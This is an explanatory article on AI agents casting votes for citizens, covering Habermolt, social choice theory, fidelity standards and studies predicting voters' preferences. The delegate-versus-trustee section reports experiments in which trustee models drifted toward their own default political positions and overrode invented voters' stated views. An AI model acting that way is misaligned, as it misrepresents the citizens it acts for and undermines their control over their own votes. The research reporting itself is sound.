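# Voting by AI proxy: can votes cast by citizens' AI agents reflect the collective will?

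## What a vote by AI proxies is, and the voting theory it depends on

In a vote by AI proxies, an AI agent, or proxy, votes on behalf of each citizen, based on what it has learned about that person's preferences. Developers usually build the agent on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and give it information about the citizen. People have little time for public decisions, so proxies could let a town or a country put hundreds of questions to all its citizens instead of a few to those who turn up. But the result may differ from the one the citizens would have reached themselves.

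### One vote from start to finish

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of nearly this kind, a public website of the same name where agents take part in discussions for their users and then vote on a joint statement.

The citizen first gives the agent information. On Habermolt, the agent interviews the user and stores the useful answers in a memory, a plain text document that it keeps for every later discussion. When a new question comes up, the agent writes a short statement of what the user would think, either from the memory alone or after a further interview on the topic. The user may never have mentioned the subject before. The agent then casts a ballot, which on Habermolt is a ranking of all the statements that agents have proposed as possible joint positions. The website counts the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two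 at a time, and displays the winner.

Most of this can happen without the user present. A timer starts the agent, which goes through the open discussions and joins those where the model rates its memory of the user as sufficient. The user can later edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking, or withdraw the opinion, and an edit triggers a recount. A weekly email points the user to the action that another model scores as most likely to misrepresent them.

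Part of a ballot comes from neither the citizen nor the model. When an agent adds a new statement, Habermolt places it in the middle of every existing ranking as a placeholder until the other agents move it up or down. Discussions also run indefinitely unless their creator closes them. A binding vote would need a closing date and a policy on ballots that no citizen has looked at. These issues have not yet arisen at a large scale on Habermolt, which had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues wrote.

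A proxy can be designed to consult its citizen more or less often. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) sketches a proxy that votes without asking when the citizen's record makes the answer clear, and asks when it doesn't. The proxy can also predict the citizen's answer to a new question and then check the prediction with the citizen, which corrects the proxy and shows the citizen how far to trust it.

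Judging such a vote takes something to compare it with. The *reference vote* is the set of ballots that the citizens would have cast themselves. A proxy's *fidelity* is the share of decisions on which it votes as its citizen would, so a proxy that matches its citizen on 90 measures out of 100 has a fidelity of 90 per cent. (Whether the reference vote expresses a collective will, or whether there is any such thing, is a further question.)

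### Simulated voters, advisers and human proxies

An AI proxy acts for a named person, who can object to what it says. Several other uses of the same technology only resemble proxy voting. For example, political campaigns have begun to test their messages on synthetic voters, which are model-generated characters with an assigned age, religion or region (Karpas, 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). These characters don't represent particular people, so nobody can object to what they say. A simulated population can still be useful to a pollster as long as its totals are accurate.

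A chatbot that gives voting advice deals with a real person, but that person still casts the vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 per cent had done so. One Dutch citizen in ten planned to use one for the parliamentary election of October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority warned against this after finding that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. A voter can ignore bad advice, at least in principle. Someone who always follows the chatbot has something close to an AI proxy, but without the record of past votes and the means of correction that a proper proxy would offer.

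AI mediators make up another group. The best known, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a group of people might all accept. The people still have to read, write and come back for the next round, so their time limits how much they can decide.

Human proxies, people who vote on someone else's behalf, also misjudge the people they represent. But each human proxy uses their own judgment, while a million AI proxies may all run on the same model, with different information about each citizen.

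### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, repeated runs will yield both. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Replies often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word or piece. This happens because computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. A server that handles many users' requests together may change that order as the number of requests changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, named this varying load as the main cause in a post that Willison (2025) excerpts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites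 tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

So a description of a proxy's answer is incomplete without its *specification*: the model and its version, the instructions, the citizen's data, the order of the options and the sampling settings. *Regeneration* means asking again, with the same specification or a changed one, and choosing which answer to keep.

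### From human proxies to augmented democracy

People have long voted through others. For example, a shareholder who cannot attend a meeting can sign a form that lets another person vote the shares. Liquid democracy extends this practice to public decisions in general. On each question, a citizen can vote directly or delegate the vote to any other citizen, who can delegate it again. Anyone who delegates a vote can take it back. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes. Many versions let people choose different delegates for different subjects. Votes can accumulate with a few delegates, but each delegate is a person whose opinions voters like Ana have chosen to rely on, whereas an AI proxy should add no opinions of its own.

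In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, describes his 2018 proposal to give each citizen a digital twin, a personal software representative that predicts how they would vote on every bill before the national parliament. He concludes from two participation websites that people had the means to vote but lacked the time and attention. Decide Madrid let residents decide on 30 million euros of public spending in one round, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, the Senador Virtual site put senate bills to the public for over a decade and got a few thousand votes per bill.

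Hidalgo's twins would learn from "active" data, such as questionnaires and the citizen's own corrections, and from "passive" data, such as reading habits and purchases. Citizens would volunteer the data, could withdraw it at any time, and would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. He points out that present-day democracy is a special case of this scheme, in which everyone has the same algorithm and it copies the votes of their local representative. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, nonbinding trials, but at the time he thought the technology was not ready, noting that his Alexa could not follow song requests in Spanish.

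Language models removed much of that obstacle. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Voting for a party saves people the work of judging each policy but forces them to accept all of its policies together. A proxy could save them the same work and still vote on each policy separately. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policies, then tested them on pairs the models had not seen. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 election.

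### Counting two options: majority rule

Even if every proxy cast exactly the ballot its citizen would have cast, someone would still have to choose how to count the ballots. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, has many results about that choice.

It begins with the *preference profile*, the list of all voters' preferences over the options. A *counting rule* is the procedure that turns such a list into a result. Three voters who must choose between two options can produce eight different profiles, and each profile can lead to a win for either option or a tie. That allows 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, by the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Most of them are absurd. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule and no other rule meets these four conditions:

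- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result does not turn against that option, and a tie turns into a win for it.

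A two-thirds requirement breaks neutrality, since it favours whichever option is the default. Giving extra weight to proxies that hold more data about their citizens would break anonymity.

May's conditions concern ballots, however, and a proxy's ballot may differ from what its citizen wants. Suppose proxies vote correctly nine times in ten for pensioners and six times in ten for students. When a pensioner switches from "no" to "yes", the chance that her proxy votes "yes" rises by 80 percentage points (from 10% to 90%), but when a student makes the same switch, it rises by only 20 (from 40% to 60%). The students therefore have a quarter of the pensioners' influence, even though majority rule treats all ballots equally.

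### Three options: Condorcet's cycle

Majority rule can fail to produce a winner when there are more than two options, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. This can happen, for example, when three citizens rank three uses for a town's grant.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bus lane | library | park |
| Ben | library | park | bus lane |
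| Chloe | park | bus lane | library |

Ana and Chloe prefer the bus lane to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the park, and Ben and Chloe prefer the park to the bus lane. Each option therefore beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Each citizen's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This means there is no *Condorcet winner*, which is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

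The town might hold the contests one after another, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. The option held back then always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result. For example, if the bus lane meets the library first, the bus lane wins and then loses to the park. Starting with either of the other pairs also gives the grant to the option held back.

How often cycles occur depends on the electorate. If every possible ranking were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large groups, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the options lie along one line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median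 voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. There is little reason to expect hundreds of unrelated measures on a ballot to lie along one line.

The Borda count avoids cycles by turning each voter's ranking into points and adding them up. With three options, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. In the town's case, every option gets six points, so all three tie. Majority rule and the Borda count may both leave a minority with nothing, vote after vote. A *proportional rule* instead gives groups of voters influence over the outcome in proportion to their size, which matters when a vote fills several seats or divides a budget.

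### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count also has a weakness, which is that the result between two options can depend on where a single voter ranks the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four options, with four points for first place down to one for last. Eight rank them z, x, y, w; six rank them x, z, w, y; and one ranks them y, x, z, w. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. If the last voter instead submits x, y, w, z, then x wins by 52 points to 51, even though every voter still ranks x and z in the same order as before.

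In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that no cleverer method of combining rankings escapes every such defect. His theorem concerns rules that produce a collective ranking of all the options, and it holds for two or more voters. If there are at least three options, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual rankings.
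- **Ordering:** the collective ranking is itself complete and consistent, with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others want.

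Head-to-head majority voting fails only on ordering. The Borda count fails on independence, and so do almost all the familiar methods that use rankings.

Collecting scores instead of rankings is one way to avoid Arrow's result, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that it works only if the scores are comparable between people in some respect. A model can score every option from 0 to 100 as easily as it can rank them. But if it gives an option 80 for Ana and 80 for Ben, that is not evidence that they want it equally, so designers would have to defend the assumption of comparability separately.

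### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The voter in the Borda example had a motive. Her true ranking puts x above z, so by filing a false ballot she got a winner she liked better, although eight of the fifteen voters had z in first place. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this temptation is close to unavoidable. Their theorem concerns rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

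- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent rankings.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter who always gets a winner that he or she likes at least as much as any other option that can win.
- **Range:** at least three different options can win, given suitable ballots.
- **Resoluteness:** the rule always names exactly one winner.
- **Strategy-proofness:** no voter can ever obtain a winner that he or she truly prefers by submitting a false ranking.

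When only two options can win, majority rule with a way to break ties satisfies the other conditions. So does choosing the median voter's favourite option when preferences are single-peaked. Outside such cases, a designer has to accept that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### What real proxies add

Voting by perfect proxies would have all of these difficulties, and real proxies add others. In the town's case, perfect proxies would produce the same cycle, so the grant would be as hard to award as before.

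The most obvious is estimation error, where a proxy misjudges its citizen's preferences. Suppose Chloe's proxy swaps her first two choices and ranks the bus lane first, then the park, then the library. The bus lane now beats both rivals by two to one. The error has turned a three-way deadlock into a clear win, and nobody could detect it from the count.

Proxies' errors do the most damage when they favour the same side. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens support a measure. If proxies misread 5 per cent of the people on each side, counted support is 51.8 per cent and the measure passes, as it should. If they misread 5 per cent of the supporters and none of the opponents, counted support falls to 49.4 per cent and the measure fails. This is *shared error*, a mistake that many proxies make in the same direction because they share a model, instructions or training data. Adding more citizens does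 not remove it. Low and colleagues found a possible sign of shared error on Habermolt. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, although almost all those agents had a substantial memory to draw on. Similar wording does not necessarily mean a wrong vote, but it suggests that the model's own tendencies affected what the agents wrote.

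If Chloe's proxy ranks the park first in one run and the bus lane first in the next, someone must also decide which ranking is her ballot. An operator who can rerun the model and choose which ranking to count has a power over the result that no returning officer has over paper ballots.

AI proxies also make strategic voting easier to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why voters may not exploit the opportunities for strategic voting that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved exist: they would need detailed information about everyone else's preferences, and enough computing power to find the best false ballot. Under some rules, that search is so hard that no known method handles every large case in reasonable time. But an organisation that runs proxies for a whole electorate already has an estimate of everyone's preferences, and could use the same servers to test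 false ballots against it.

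## Deciding what the proxies' result should match

How faithful a proxy is depends on which of a citizen's possible ballots it should match. Suppose a resident would vote against a bus lane today. After a weekend of reading about traffic and arguing with neighbours, she might vote for it. The lane might also make her better off over the next twenty years, whatever she thinks of it. A designer could therefore build proxies to match the ballots citizens would cast today, those they would cast after reading and discussion, or those that serve their long-term interests.

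The idea that a person has more than one set of preferences is old in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow described an "idealist" view in which everyone has an everyday ranking of the options and a truer one that would apply under ideal conditions. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) quotes the passage.

Today's ballots are the easiest standard to test proxies against, because the designer can ask a sample of citizens to vote and compare the results (though some citizens will have no settled view for a proxy to match). Considered ballots are harder, but a designer can observe them through Deliberative Polls, which List (2017) describes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. Between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people answer questions about a policy, receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend in group discussion and then answer the same questions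 again. They tend to learn more and change some of their opinions, but they don't normally reach unanimity. A designer could check proxies against the second set of answers. Without such a panel, a proxy has to guess which arguments would persuade its citizen, and the model's own opinions can easily influence that guess.

Long-term interests have no corresponding test. No one ever casts a ballot that records what turned out to be good for them.

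### Matching every ballot or only the outcome

The designer must also decide whether proxies have to reproduce each ballot or only the result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines representation by the result. Under its definition, an agent represents a person if replacing her with the agent leads to an outcome that is, on average, worth as much to the participants as the outcome if she had taken part herself.

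Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the obvious alternative, requiring each agent to be a clone, both too strong and too weak as a test. A clone gives every possible reply with the same probability as the person would. The test is too strong because much of what people say has no effect on the decision. "No thanks" and "I'd rather not", for example, are the same vote. It is also too weak, because real agents are only approximate copies, and scoring their replies one at a time would miss how errors can build up. In a procedure with several rounds, a small mismatch in one round changes what everyone responds to in the next.

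Their own measure compares what happens at the end:

gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with their agents )

Here τ is a decision procedure, ω is the outcome it produces, and Q is a way of valuing outcomes for each participant. E is the average over repeated runs, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. Taking the maximum scores the agents on the procedure and valuation where they do worst. A gap of zero means perfect representation. Adding procedures to the list can only make the test harder to pass.

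Jarrett and colleagues prove that clones always pass this test, and that other agents can pass it too when part of what participants say makes no difference to the expected payoffs. Matching outcomes is therefore the weaker requirement. For example, suppose 60 out of 100 citizens support a measure in a yes/no vote, and the proxies misread ten supporters and ten opponents. The count is still 60 to 40, although 20 proxies have voted against their citizens' wishes. The outcome can also be wrong when fidelity is high, since a few errors on one side can tip a close vote.

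The outcome test is also a poor measure of any one proxy. In a large electorate, a single ballot almost never changes the result, so a proxy that voted at random for Ana would nearly always pass. A designer who cares about Ana as well as the town also has to measure how faithfully each proxy represents its citizen.

Jarrett and colleagues tried out their definition on records of 1,662 small-group discussions in the United Kingdom, with 2,290 participants. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, read a draft consensus statement from an AI mediator and wrote a critique of it. The mediator then used the critiques to revise the statement. The researchers trained two language models to write the critiques in the participants' place, then tested them on 330 discussions among 462 people who were not in the training data.

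When trained agents replaced everyone's critiques, the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as the originals, or only slightly less. Untrained agents made the statements significantly worse. The difference was harder to see when an agent replaced only one person. In that case, a separate AI rater that compared each new statement with the original scored even the weakest agent's results only 13 per cent below the ceiling, against 30 per cent when agents replaced the whole group. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. Such a procedure limits the damage a poor representative can do, but it may also limit what a good one can achieve for its citizen.

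The critiques also varied in quality. One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances.

This is evidence that the method is feasible, but not that it would work in a real vote. The agents worked from opinions that participants had just written on the same topic. A model that predicts agreement scored each outcome, and no participant judged whether the agent had represented them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for testing procedures in simulation before people use them, and do not recommend that agents replace people in real decisions.

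### Delegates and trustees

The choice between following a citizen's wishes and serving her interests is much older than AI. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes his constituents his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

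In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model takes each role. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on 15 policies on their behalf. Ten were contested, including the minimum wage, abortion, immigration, universal healthcare and state pensions. The other five covered subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. The researchers also wrote an opposite version of every policy.

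As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit if the proposal passed and if it failed. In one version of the trustee, the model gave each result a short-term and a long-term score from 0 to 100, and a formula combined them:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. Take Maria, an invented Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. U is then 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no, and the two are equal when α is one half. Whoever sets α therefore decides how Maria's trustee votes, which is yes if α is below one half and no if it is above.

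A second version of the trustee used six scores, one for each five-year period over thirty years, and multiplied each score by a higher power of α than the one before. In this version, an α close to 1 gives the distant future nearly full weight, which is the opposite of its effect in the first version.

The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without mentioning any voter. This table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched that default position.

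| Votes agreeing with the model's default | Delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The default positions leaned liberal, so most of the change was in votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent with delegates to 92 per cent with trustees, although no voter had changed their mind.

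Trustees also moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Among Republican profiles, agreement with expert opinion across the five subjects rose from 68 to 87 per cent. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit of trustees. But the models' defaults matched the expert position on almost all of these proposals, so trustees that simply drifted towards those defaults would have produced much the same figures. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shift came from better judgment or from a bias that happens to agree with the experts.

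Another problem is that the trustees estimated only how much each voter would gain. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her family. As a delegate, GPT-4o expected her to oppose a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension far above the alternative in both the short and the long term, so her vote is yes at any value of α. The scores leave out her objection, which was about what governments should do. People often vote for what they think is right even when it leaves them worse off, and a trustee of this kind treats that as a mistake.

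Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether they would have welcomed the trustee. Newer models may behave differently, but the larger model from each company shifted more on contested policies, which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

The delegate seems the safer default for a binding vote. A delegate proxy can still show its citizen the long-term case against her position and let her decide. A citizen who wants a trustee should have to ask for one and be able to see the weights it uses.

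### Nine voters, three winners

Perfectly faithful proxies give the designer the right ballots, but that doesn't settle whether the ballots express a collective will. Suppose nine citizens are choosing among options A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Counting rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
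| Runoff between the top two | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda (3, 2 and 1 points) | B 20, A 17, C 17 | B |
| Head-to-head majorities | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |

Each of the three options wins under at least one of the four rules, even though all four use the same ballots, everyone voted sincerely, and there is no cycle.

The rule also determines which proxy errors matter. Suppose one of the two citizens who rank B first has a proxy that swaps her second and third choices. A, not C, then wins their runoff by five to four, while the winners under the other three rules stay the same. These proxies would therefore fail the outcome test of Jarrett and colleagues only under the runoff rule.

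In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, argued from cases like this that the outcomes of votes are meaningless as statements of a popular will. His argument ran roughly as follows. Reasonable rules pick different winners from the same ballots, and no argument shows that one rule is uniquely fair. Under head-to-head voting, majorities can also go round in a cycle, which lets whoever controls the agenda choose the winner. Voters can misreport their preferences too, and since nobody can tell which results involve manipulation, nobody can work back from a result to what people wanted. Riker concluded that populism fails "merely because it is empty", in a line quoted by Econlib. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the view that the will of the people ought to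 be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

Riker still wanted to keep elections. As Schwartzberg (2015) explains in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, he thought their purpose was to make it possible to remove officials. That is little help in designing a vote by proxies on policies, where there is no official to remove. It may not justify elections either, because whether an official is removed can depend on the voting rule. If A is the incumbent in the nine-voter case, plurality keeps A in office and the other three rules remove A.

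### Three replies to Riker

The political theorist Gerry Mackie disputes Riker's facts. He argues that the common voting rules diverge in invented examples but tend to agree on the preferences of real voters. He illustrates the divergence with 100 voters, in groups of 40, 35 and 25, who hold the same three rankings as the nine above, but he regards such profiles as unusual. He cites Regenwetter and colleagues, who found no majority cycles in election surveys from three years in Germany and four in the United States. Mackie also examined about two dozen published claims of cycles in real politics and found that almost none held up.

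He adds that even a cycle can contain information about what people want. In one example, one voter ranks X, Y, Z, 49 rank Z, X, Y, and the other 49 rank Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. But 98 of the 99 voters prefer Z to X, so it would be strange to say that the group has no preference between the two. The Borda count elects Z.

Mackie holds that a democratic rule should give every voter equal influence and choose an outcome near the centre of what voters want. This is a reason to prefer B in the nine-voter case, where five citizens put A last and nobody puts B last. A defender of plurality could still object that only two people put B first.

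Mackie is a party to this dispute, but List agrees that cycles seem to be rare in practice. List also says that no single rule is best in every context, and he separates two problems that Riker treated as one, *instability* (majority cycles) and *ambiguity* (results that depend on the procedure). The survey evidence is stronger against instability than against ambiguity. But those surveys concern elections, and a proxy vote on forty ways to spend a budget might produce quite different patterns. A designer could check by collecting rankings from a sample of citizens and counting them under several rules before the real vote.

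The second, more philosophical reply is *Democracy and social choice* (Coleman and Ferejohn, 1986). On Mackie's account, it argues that a populist can treat the popular will as an independent standard, and votes as imperfect evidence of it, instead of having to define the will as whatever the voting procedure produces. Votes may then point to a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single one. Some questions may have no correct answer, in which case any agreed convention will do.

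This makes Riker's examples less alarming, since imperfect voting rules can give different results even when a popular will exists. Mackie thinks this is still not enough to answer Riker, who could accept that a popular will exists and deny that any voting rule can detect it. Proxies also weaken the evidence, because a proxy's ballot is only evidence of the citizen's ballot, which is in turn evidence of the popular will. A larger electorate doesn't help if the proxies make the same errors.

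John Dryzek and Christian List gave the third reply in 2003, in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*. They argue that discussion before a vote can help create the conditions for a meaningful result. For example, it might make preferences single-peaked, which rules out cycles. People who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what the disagreement is about, such as a trade-off between jobs and the environment, and therefore on how to order the options along that scale.

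There is some evidence for this. List reports that in nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues, preferences tended to be closer to single-peaked after discussion than before. The change was larger among participants who ended up better informed, and larger on less prominent issues such as energy supply than on prominent ones such as the future of the Australian monarchy. The latter finding partly supports Riker, who had accepted that a shared dimension would guarantee a consistent result but expected to find one only on minor issues. Mackie objects that discussion had hardly any problem to solve, since cycles are rare without it.

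Discussion of this kind would not settle the nine-voter case, though, because those preferences are already single-peaked, with B in the middle, and the rules still produce different winners. A shared dimension does provide an argument for B, the median voter's favourite, but the town would still have to adopt a rule that elects that candidate.

Together, the replies make Riker's conclusion look too strong, though none of them shows that every set of ballots contains a single collective will that the right voting rule would reveal. In most real electorates, several reasonable rules would probably produce similar results from people's preferences. Where the results differ, a community can choose a rule for reasons it can defend.

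### What to fix before the vote

These choices should be made before the proxies produce any ballots. Once an operator holds the rankings of all nine citizens, it can count them under four rules in less than a second and announce the one that gives the result it prefers. It can choose α in a trustee proxy the same way.

The designer has to choose the *standard* first, because it determines what data the proxies need and what counts as an error. "Represent the citizen" is too vague. The designer has to say whether the proxies should match the ballot a citizen would cast today, the ballot they would cast after considering the issues, or a judgment about their interests, and how to check the match. If the standard is considered ballots, for example, the designer also has to decide who writes the briefing materials, since different materials could lead to different ballots.

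The *rule* has to cover ties and any runoff as well as the main count. The choice of rule also affects how accurate the proxies need to be. Under plurality, a proxy only has to get its citizen's first choice right, while under Borda an error anywhere in the ranking can matter.

The *agenda* includes the list of options, their wording and any order in which they face each other. In the nine-voter case under plurality, A wins when all three options are on the list. Without B, C beats A five votes to four. So whoever decides whether to include B also decides whether A or C wins, even though B loses under plurality.

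Wording can matter just as much when a model does the voting. As a trustee in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, GPT-4o mini cast 97 per cent of its votes for raising tariffs on most imports and, when the question was reversed, all of its votes for keeping tariffs low. GPT-4o was less inconsistent, casting 44 per cent for raising them and 100 per cent for keeping them low, and Claude Sonnet was almost perfectly consistent. A designer can easily test for this by putting each question to the proxies in both forms. If the two totals contradict each other, the citizens should vote on that question themselves.

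## Learning a citizen's preferences and testing the proxy

A delegate proxy has to predict how its citizen would vote on measures she may never have heard of. It can draw on what she has told it, any record of her earlier choices, and what the model learned in training about people like her.

### What a proxy can learn from

Every source of information costs the citizen something, usually time or privacy, and every source has gaps.

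| Source | Cost to the citizen | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic description (age, education, party) | A minute or two | All differences between people who fit the same description |
| Past votes | No effort if a record exists, but secret ballots leave none | New subjects, and the reasons for each vote |
| Choices between pairs of proposals | A few seconds per pair | Whether she wants either proposal at all |
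| Interview | An hour or two | Her view of specific trade-offs, if she describes herself only in general terms |
| Personal writing | No extra effort, but a loss of privacy | Subjects she never writes about |

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested several sources of information about the same people. An AI voice interviewer spoke for two hours each with 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys. A language model then predicted each participant's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion.

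| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The interview was about as useful as the surveys, so a town with a limited budget might do better with a questionnaire. Neither improved predictions of what participants did in economic games with real payoffs.

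An agent given only a demographic description does badly partly because it casts much the same ballot for everyone who fits that description. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, reports that agents built on survey answers gave more varied responses than agents built on demographics alone.

Past votes look like a promising way to learn a citizen's preferences. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which language models accurately predicted a person's votes on some policy statements from their votes on others. A town could collect such votes by asking citizens to fill out a practice ballot.

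### Fine-tuning and written profiles

The simplest way to give a model this information is to put it in the instructions, as Fulay and colleagues did with the biographies of their invented voters. The model stays the same for everyone, and a citizen can read her profile, correct a line and see whether the vote changes.

*Fine-tuning* adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, by training it further on examples. Each example contains a description of a person, a question and that person's answer. Few people have answered enough questions to train a model of their own, so developers usually pool many people's answers. The model learns how different kinds of people tend to answer, and it still needs the citizen's profile to predict her answers.

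Park and colleagues got their best result, 75.2 per cent, from a fine-tuned model that had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. A town would have no such answers for a new measure unless it first asked some citizens to vote on it. Predictions would probably be less accurate without them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises work by Kim and Lee in which a fine-tuned model was good at filling in answers missing from a survey, but less good at predicting answers to questions that nobody had been asked.

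### The Brazilian experiment

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports the experiment on Brazil's 2022 election that also appears in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. Visitors to a website chose between proposals such as curbing tax evasion (from Lula's programme) and privatising more state companies (from Bolsonaro's). The data cover 267 participants, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices, or about 33 choices per person.

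The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Each training example gave a participant's sex, age, education, political orientation and location, along with a pair of proposals and the participant's choice. A second copy of each example listed the proposals in reverse order, because the order can affect a model's answer.

The models therefore had only demographic descriptions of the people in the test half, so the experiment tested how well a model can guess a stranger's choices from such a description. This is easier to arrange than a test of personal proxies, but probably a harder task for the model. Gudiño and colleagues contrast their short descriptions with the digital twin of Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, which learned from many of his books, a source of data that few citizens could provide.

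LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 per cent, Mistral 69.4 per cent and Falcon 69.3 per cent. BERT, an older and smaller model included for comparison, did no better than chance. Without fine-tuning, the main models always picked whichever proposal came first. Even after fine-tuning, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon, and not the more accurate LLaMA-2, gave the same answer more than 70 per cent of the time when the proposals were swapped.

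The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and a rival's, every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the rule. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could make no prediction, but the models were right 65 to 77 per cent of the time.

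So the models had learned something besides party loyalty. They may simply have learned which proposals are popular, since they had trained on other people's choices among the same 67 proposals. Comparing the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal of the pair would have been useful, but the paper doesn't do this.

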